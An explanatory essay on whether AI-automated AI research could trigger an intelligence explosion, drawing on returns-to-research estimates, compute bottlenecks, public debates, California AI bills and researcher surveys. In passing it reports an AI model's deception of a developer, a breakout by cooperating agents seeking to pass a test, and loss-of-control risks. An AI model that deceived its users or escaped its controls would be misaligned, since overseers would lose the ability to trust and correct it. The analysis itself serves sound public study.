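If AI took over AI research, the effect on progress would depend on r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Nobody has measured r well for the largest language models. Epoch AI's estimates for older kinds of software include about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for the efficiency of image recognition. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle.

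| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, low | 0.4 | 2.8 times |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Davidson and Houlden, middle | 1.2 | 0.89 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Davidson and Houlden, high | 3.6 | 0.61 times |

The range is consistent with both a process that quickly fades and one that explodes. These estimates also depend on rough guesses about how much research people did in the past, so a central value slightly above 1 is only weak evidence for an explosion.

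The need for experiments raises the threshold. Suppose research effort is labour^γ × computers^(1−γ), AI supplies all the labour, and the number of computers is fixed. Doubling AI capability then multiplies research effort by only 2^γ, so growth accelerates only if

r > 1/γ

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for γ because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American research and development spending. At that value, r must be above 1.43, slightly more than the estimate for image recognition. The threshold rises to 1.8 with Greenblatt's γ of 0.55, and to 2 with Cotra's assumption that labour and computers matter equally. The lower values of γ seem more suitable for AI companies because they spend far more on computers than most research organisations do.

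Even this formula assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat. Whitfill and Wu test that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on research computing and wages at AI companies. They estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computers. In their first model, labour replaces computers easily, so an explosion could happen with a fixed stock of computers. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the best AI models, and its estimate of σ is close to zero. If that is right, a thousand times as much labour on the same computers would produce almost no extra progress, compared with about 45 times as much progress under Greenblatt's formula.

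The choice therefore depends on how large an experiment must be. If researchers can test most ideas on small models, as Karpathy's agent did, a fixed number of computers allows as many useful experiments as before. If they must use models nearly as large as the best ones, the same computers can run fewer experiments each time the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu say their data are limited, and they hope to run controlled trials.

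Researchers probably need both kinds of experiment, as Sutskever's exchange with Patel about the transformer suggests. In practice the number of computers isn't fixed, so a bottleneck might slow an intelligence explosion to the rate at which companies can buy chips.

This dispute matters for LeCun's claim that a sudden change is impossible. If σ is close to zero, limited computing power would support his claim, at least for an explosion driven by software alone. But the same data also fit a model with no such barrier, so they can't justify calling a sudden change impossible. They don't show that a hard takeoff is likely either, and a doubling of the pace over a year is far from a jump within weeks.

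### A steady speed-up or an accelerating one

A single acceleration doesn't prove that AI is improving itself in a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and steepening curves to four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which people invented. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024. METR's baseline period began a month earlier, so Anthropic's recent acceleration is in addition to most of the 2024 acceleration.

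How the pace of progress changes next will be more informative. If AI gave researchers a fixed amount of help, progress would speed up and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. AI's help would have to keep increasing for progress to continue at twice the old rate without faster growth in computing. In an intelligence explosion, that help would increase fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

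A sign of an intelligence explosion would be that each equal gain in capability takes less time than the one before, after allowing for growth in computing power. The table compares progress that stays at twice the old rate with progress that starts there and doubles in speed every year. It gives progress as the number of years it would have taken at the old rate.

| Time from the start | Steady speed-up | Accelerating speed-up |
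|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.9 |
| 18 months | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8.7 |

In the first six months, the accelerating case averages 2.4 times the old rate. METR's confidence interval includes both 2 and 2.4, so a measurement with similar precision wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases. In the next six months, the accelerating case averages 3.4 times the old rate, which would be much easier to detect.

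Outsiders may be late to notice a change in pace because they see only the public models. Mowshowitz notes that progress across Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the usual pace before and after it. Including the newer internal models makes that explanation less convincing and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Karpathy's view that the loop is business as usual also depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If it settles at about twice its old rate, he could say that AI is one more tool that helps people build better tools, though an unusually good one. He could even describe the accelerations in 2024 and since October 2025 as ordinary bumps in a long curve. If equal gains keep taking less time over several generations of models, his smooth curve is wrong, even if the effect hasn't yet appeared in GDP.

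Testing this requires a measure of capability that still works as models improve, and Anthropic's existing benchmarks are running out of hard questions. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have published their companies' records of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Loss doesn't depend on how well a model was prepared for particular tests, but it doesn't capture anything that reinforcement learning adds. A feedback loop that mostly improved reinforcement learning could therefore speed up without changing the loss curve.

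*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, partly because nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The figures on computing power could help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli if they include how much Anthropic uses for experiments. But during METR's visit, Anthropic cancelled a check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

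## What public debates and audience votes showed

In 2023 almost none of these measurements existed, and people instead debated AI's future in front of audiences. Three widely watched discussions took place that summer, and in 2024 many of the same people fought over a proposed California law. LeCun or Ng took part in all but one of these disputes. The participants mostly argued about whether AI might destroy humanity, and often mentioned the speed of self-improvement only in passing.

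### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, defended the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The table follows a summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by von Wendt (2023), who admits he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark.

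| Speaker | Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes |
| LeCun | Yes, but important parts are missing | No, people will keep it under control |
| Mitchell | No | No, the idea has no basis in science |

On whether superintelligence was coming, LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his partner.

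The best exchange on takeoff was between Tegmark and LeCun. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording, Tegmark argued that technology's potential for damage has grown with its power, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He said trial and error works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI, which could also improve itself and share each new skill with other AIs. LeCun answered that engineers would start with a machine about as clever as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and only then build a cleverer one. His answer addressed the size of each step rather than the size of a possible mistake, and neither man seems to have said how long a step would take.

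The moderator, Griffiths (2023), interviewed all four speakers beforehand. Tegmark told him that self-improving AI felt much less abstract now that companies had taught GPT-4 to write code. LeCun said it was hard enough to get the best AI to "run without crashing for an hour", and bet that language models of the current type would disappear within five years. That bet runs until mid-2028, but the leading systems of 2026 are built on language models. Tegmark's remark has held up better, although the people he mentioned who expected superhuman AI within two years were wrong.

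LeCun gave Griffiths a new argument for trusting people to stop developing dangerous technology. In the 1950s, he said, engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and gave them up as too dangerous. That was real restraint, but their countries also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons because each was afraid of falling behind. AI companies racing each other seem closer to the nuclear weapons case.

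Mitchell challenged the evidence that AI systems could act on their own. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. She found that a person had suggested using such a worker and had typed everything in, because GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Her correction was fair in 2023, but it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos 5's deception of a real developer in 2026.

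### What the vote measured

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so people voted again by email afterwards. Von Wendt first reported that support had fallen to 61 percent, but a reader commenting under his post quoted the organiser's later count of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of 3 points and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives a swing of 4 points, probably because of rounding.

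They won because the winner is the side that gains support, even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The gain may not be real. Von Wendt says nobody knows how many people answered the email. If 500 randomly chosen people had answered, sampling error alone would be about 4 points in either direction. But the sample wasn't random, and the people who replied may have been the ones with the strongest feelings.

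A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the figures show only a net swing of 3 points. The swing would be the same if 10 percent had moved against the motion and 7 percent towards it.

Even a perfect count would have measured only how well four speakers persuaded people who had bought tickets to a debate about AI risk. It would have been weak evidence of what the wider public thought and no evidence about r, the returns to research. The motion didn't mention an intelligence explosion, and von Wendt, replying to a reader, wrote that nobody had argued for a hard takeoff. A voter could support the motion out of fear of terrorists using AI, without expecting AI to improve itself, while someone who expected an explosion could oppose it because they trusted LeCun's guardrails to keep the result harmless.

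### Hotz against Yudkowsky

George Hotz and Yudkowsky focused more on speed in their 90-minute YouTube debate on 15 August 2023, which Patel moderated. Hotz is a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a driver-assistance company. The debate had no formal motion or vote. Hotz accepted that AI could improve itself but denied that a program on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone, and wanted extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

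Hotz, who blogs as geohot, gave his reasons the next day (geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*). By his estimate, all the world's computers could perform 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10^21 calculations a second, and all human brains together 160,000 zettaflops. The machines were therefore about 16 doublings behind:

2 × 2^16 ≈ 131,000

He thought the stock of computing power doubled every four years, so the machines would match humanity in about 64 years. He concluded that their rise would be "slow and predictable".

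The calculation leaves out improvements in software. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency increases sixfold every year, which would amount to 16 doublings in a little over six years with no new computers. Gains on benchmarks may not carry over to everything a brain does, so six years isn't a forecast. But a calculation that counts only hardware can't rule out an explosion driven by software. AI also doesn't need to match all of humanity to take over AI research, because only a tiny fraction of people do that research.

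Hotz also has an unusual idea of slow growth. He reckoned that machines multiply about ten times as fast as people ever have, and that as they take over the work, the economy might double every two years instead of every 23. He thought this sounded "awesome", and that only something like a doubling every day would be scary. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year. Karpathy also calls the future gradual, but he expects growth of 2 percent a year.

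Yudkowsky mainly replied that the speed didn't matter much, because an AI would need only a large enough lead over people, however long it took to gain it. Hotz said several times that they had agreed there would be no hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky kept answering that he hadn't agreed and only thought his case didn't depend on one. Hotz said time mattered because people could use it to solve the problem of controlling AI. Yudkowsky had seen the people working on that problem and didn't think they would solve it in any realistic amount of time.

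Hotz seems right that a slower takeoff gives people more chances, and Yudkowsky seems right that a slow one could still end badly. But they never tested either claim against a particular rate of progress, such as Hotz's two-year doubling. A viewer complained in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that they had passed over the hard takeoff too quickly. Miessler (2023) found the debate fun but frustrating because he thought all such debates fail to isolate the disagreement (*Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*).

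Hotz was pleased that they had found one factual disagreement, over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this problem, both players do well if they cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Yudkowsky thought that very intelligent AIs would find a way to trust each other. Researchers have proved that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Hotz was 99 percent sure that complex systems in the real world could not, partly because no sensible negotiator would hand over its source code.

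The question matters for LeCun's plan to have good AIs stop bad ones, which would fail if the AIs sided with each other. The closest thing to an experiment so far is the breakout of OpenAI's cooperating agents in July 2026. But those agents all wanted to pass the same test, so they had little reason to betray each other, and cooperation was much easier than in Hotz's problem.

### Ng and Hinton

Ng's conversation with Hinton was friendlier. In early June 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including Hinton and Bengio, had just signed the statement on extinction. Ng wrote in his newsletter, under the heading *Existential Risk?*, that he respected some of the signers but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also asked publicly whom he should talk to about it (Lang, 2023, *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*).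 Within days he published a video of himself and Hinton.

They agreed that AI researchers need something like the consensus climate scientists have reached, according to AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. As long as researchers disagree, Hinton said, other people can pick whichever opinion suits them. They also agreed that researchers should settle whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Hinton thought chatbots do, because predicting the next word well requires complicated interactions between learned features, much as in a brain. He didn't think this was the same as counting which words tend to appear together.

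The comparison with climate science is imperfect because climate scientists could measure warming that had already begun, whereas Ng and Hinton disagreed about something that hadn't happened. Agreeing on whether AI understands wouldn't have settled much about an intelligence explosion either. If an AI finds better training methods, the next model improves whether or not anyone says the AI understood what it was doing.

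### Where the sides talked past each other

The speakers had real disagreements about whether language models could lead to superhuman AI, whether people would have time to correct mistakes, and whether good AIs would outmatch bad ones. LeCun had argued about all three with Yudkowsky in April 2023, and about the last two with Russell and Bengio in 2019.

Other disagreements came partly from the wording. Bengio took the Toronto motion to be about what could happen. He told Griffiths that the missing ingredients might take a few years or decades to find, and asked, "can we take a chance?" LeCun and Mitchell took it to be about what was likely. LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell called it very low without giving a number. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent could have voted either way, depending on how they read "poses a threat".

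Von Wendt's post originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

LeCun and Bengio also treated safety work differently. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, whereas Bengio wanted people to admit the threat so that they would do that work. They could have agreed on how dangerous an AI without safeguards would be and still voted on opposite sides.

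Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as disinformation and bias. That was an argument about priorities, and its truth did not depend on how large the risk was. Bengio pointed out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had long worked on present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of power.

The most important confusion on this subject is between the risk of extinction and the speed of AI progress. Christiano is a gradualist, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These positions are consistent because a gradual process can still reach a dangerous point soon if it is already well advanced. They will puzzle anyone who finds gradualism reassuring,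 as LeCun and Hotz do.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California legislators took up the argument when they considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

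Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. Their views on timing explain much of the disagreement. If dangerous AI might be only a few years away, a state has to write its rules before anyone knows exactly what the danger will look like. Bengio had told Griffiths that he would want to start even if it were 20 or 30 years away, given how slowly governments had dealt with climate change. If dangerous AI is many decades away, or requires a design nobody has invented, the rules burden developers now and may regulate the wrong kind of system. LeCun thought the bill would badly damage AI research for the sake of an imaginary risk. He and Ng also worried about open-source developers, who can't control how others use a model after releasing it.

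Ng's objection to regulating large models dated from his 2023 statement for the Senate, in which he compared the models to electric motors. A motor can be used in a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone, whether it has 2 horsepower or 100. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors.

Regulating applications is sensible for most uses of AI, but AI, unlike a motor, could design better versions of itself. A law about applications wouldn't cover an intelligence explosion inside a company until the company released something. SB 1047 would have covered the developer before then, so its supporters had the better argument about this danger.

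The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reasons were similar to Ng's. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so LeCun and Ng got the veto they wanted without persuading him that the danger was remote.

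Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A self-improvement loop would start with that internal use. The law again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below that line. Ng had argued against covering any models on the grounds that size is a poor guide to danger. He was right about size, but here that is a reason for a law to cover more models.

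## How widely AI researchers share these doubts

The Toronto vote polled ticket buyers, so surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to whether the field agrees with LeCun, Ng, Karpathy, Sutskever and Suleyman. In 2009 leading researchers mostly doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Later surveys found researchers divided, although most respondents to one 2025 survey agreed with LeCun and Sutskever that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

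### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng. They corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The panel members who studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems. Ng's later comments about Mars fitted what senior colleagues already thought. But some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely its different forms were.

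The panel's two chairs summarised the discussion without reporting a vote, so it is unclear how many members disagreed. They also noted that AI scientists at the time openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Some of these researchers later became less relaxed. About five years afterwards, in a set of slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change in sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were beginning to interpret visual input. In 2026 Horvitz, who had co-written the sceptical 2009 summary, and another former panelist, Sheila McIlraith, joined Chan and other co-authors in arguing that an explosion was possible and that governments should urgently prepare for it. They were only two of the 25 panelists, too few to show a trend.

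### Asking about the explosion directly

Early polls were small. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, mention one of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and another of 35 people at a 2011 conference. In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, 170 of 549 people replied (31 percent). They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would one day exist, and to say how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30. Most respondents thought a quick jump unlikely, but few seem to have considered it "utterly impossible", as LeCun does.

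The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more people, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks them how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct": if AI did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in under five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

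| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 29% likely or quite likely, 21% about even, 50% unlikely or quite unlikely |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The median answer was "about even" |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | A majority said "about even" or higher |

Only some of the respondents to each survey saw this question. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) were identical to those of 2016, so the two surveys are easy to compare. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2025, AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* that the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, would be available soon.

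These answers are most relevant to Karpathy's claim that progress will stay smooth, because a tenfold acceleration within five years would be a very visible break. Half of the respondents in 2016 thought it unlikely, so many researchers agreed with him, but there was no consensus. The answers reveal little about Ng's claim, since the question is about what happens once AI does nearly all the research, and someone who expected that in 2150 could still answer "quite likely".

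Thorstad writes that only a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. This is consistent with the surveys because his version of the hypothesis is much stronger than the surveys' version. It requires growth to keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Progress could become ten times as fast and then level off without meeting that requirement.

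### Three sources from 2025

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI asked its members how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 76 percent of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely. This is the best survey evidence for LeCun's and Sutskever's views.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents; 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. AAAI invited its whole community, and the report's introduction gives no response rate. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body. If only 31 percent had answered the question about AGI, the 76 percent would be about 112 people.

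The respondents may also have thought that AI lacked symbolic techniques, meaning ones based on explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. LeCun and Sutskever are looking for something else, so respondents who agree with them that AI needs new ideas may disagree with them about which ones.

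The question about AGI doesn't mention self-improvement. A respondent could doubt that scaling would produce AGI and still think, as Patel does, that current methods would automate enough AI research to find whatever else AGI requires.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about self-improvement in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, of whom about 14 percent agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

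Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least 11 people must have held both views, since the two groups total 36.

Several of the doubts resemble those of the five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. This is close to Sutskever's point about research taste. One company researcher thought an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement was mistaken and expected self-improvement to arrive gradually, much as Karpathy does.

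The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. One academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep their best research systems for internal use, where academics couldn't see them, so the gap may widen.

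The third source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. In 2025 its experts on average gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a 28 percent chance to slow progress, and the rest to something in between. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, which would easily qualify as an intelligence explosion. But AI also writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer, so experts who expected an explosion in AI research without these might have hesitated to choose the rapid scenario.

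### Wording, missing replies and old answers

Rewording a survey question can move the answers by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Ng's "decades" fits either date, though someone calling him complacent would quote 2047 and someone defending him would quote 2116.

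Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

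Missing replies are a different problem. With a response rate of 15 percent, 85 out of every 100 people invited didn't answer, and they may have thought differently. Suppose a share p of the replies express some view, and people with that view were k times as likely as others to reply. Then the share of everyone invited who hold the view is

(p/k) / (p/k + 1 − p)

| How likely people with the view were to reply | If 50% of replies express it | If 76% of replies express it |
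|---|---|---|
| As likely as others | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 40% | 68% |
| 3 times as likely | 25% | 51% |

In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant pointed out that the largest measured differences between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold, and considered a threefold effect implausible for a survey about AI progress in general. If that is right, nonresponse could easily change which side has a majority on the explosion argument. AAAI's 76 percent would remain a majority even with a threefold effect, though AAAI's respondents had more ways to self-select.

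Time may matter most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It also reports that a quarter of the 2025 expert panel gave AI a chance of about 81 percent or more of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. The pessimists hadn't called this impossible, but it happened about 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

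The AAAI survey and the survey by Field and colleagues both finished collecting answers before December 2025, when Karpathy says coding agents began to work. Their respondents also couldn't have known about METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Many may have changed their minds since, as Patel did, but individual cases don't show how far the whole field has moved. The older surveys are therefore poor evidence of what researchers think in December 2026, though they remain good evidence of earlier opinion.

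### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breakout, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon advance faster than anyone can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

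akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day:

| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

The total had reached 1,324 by early August. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists Sutskever among the signatories. He evidently thinks the world should prepare to slow automated research, even though he has said current methods lack something important.

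Comparing the statement's 1,134 signatures with AAAI's 475 survey respondents doesn't show that opinion has swung, because a survey counts people on both sides and a petition counts only supporters. The signatures don't distinguish employees who disagreed from those who didn't care or never saw the statement. Nearly half came from Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged some colleagues to do the same. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as researchers, and 267 people signed anonymously.

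Signing didn't require believing that an explosion was likely, either. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent could reasonably want the tools to exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

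The letter does show that the concern isn't confined to outsiders or to one company. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, as did Anthropic's chief science officer. When the AAAI panel met in 2009, its chairs could still describe the alarm as coming mainly from futurists, novelists and other non-experts.

### Who gains from which belief

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is worth much more if language models can't reach human level, and Sutskever's company needs investors to believe that an important idea is missing and that he might have it. Ng builds start-ups, which strict AI rules could hurt, and teaches AI skills, which fewer people might pay to learn if they expected AI to do the work. Microsoft sells AI, so it benefits when customers find Suleyman's products both powerful and safe. Microsoft also led an open letter in July in favour of models that anyone can download, which 235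 companies signed, according to Willison. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign it.

Companies that warn of an explosion have interests too. A company can raise money and hire more easily if investors and recruits believe it is close to automating AI research. Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies had an incentive to exaggerate. The ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report repeats the charge that companies stress extreme dangers to make their work seem important and to distract from present harms, but it sensibly questions whether a company benefits from people thinking that its product will end humanity. Academics have less money at stake, but they can lose funding or their colleagues' respect by taking the idea seriously.

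A speaker's stake in a claim can change how much a listener should learn from hearing it. Suppose a person with no stake would make the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. A listener who thought the claim was 50 percent likely should move to 75 percent on hearing it. A person who profits from the claim might make it 90 percent of the time either way, and then the listener should stay at 50 percent, because the statement is no evidence for or against the claim. The listener has to look at other evidence, such as AMI's published experiments or METR's audit of Anthropic.

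Researchers' financial interests can also result from their beliefs. In 2024, LeCun was already saying that language models were a dead end, even though he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He probably founded AMI Labs because he believed this. His concession in Seoul about mathematics and software is more credible because it doesn't help his company.

Karpathy's incentives have changed the most, because he made his forecasts before he joined Anthropic. Sceptics can attribute any new expectation of an explosion to his employer, but his old doubts will deserve more weight than they did in 2025 if he repeats them while working there.
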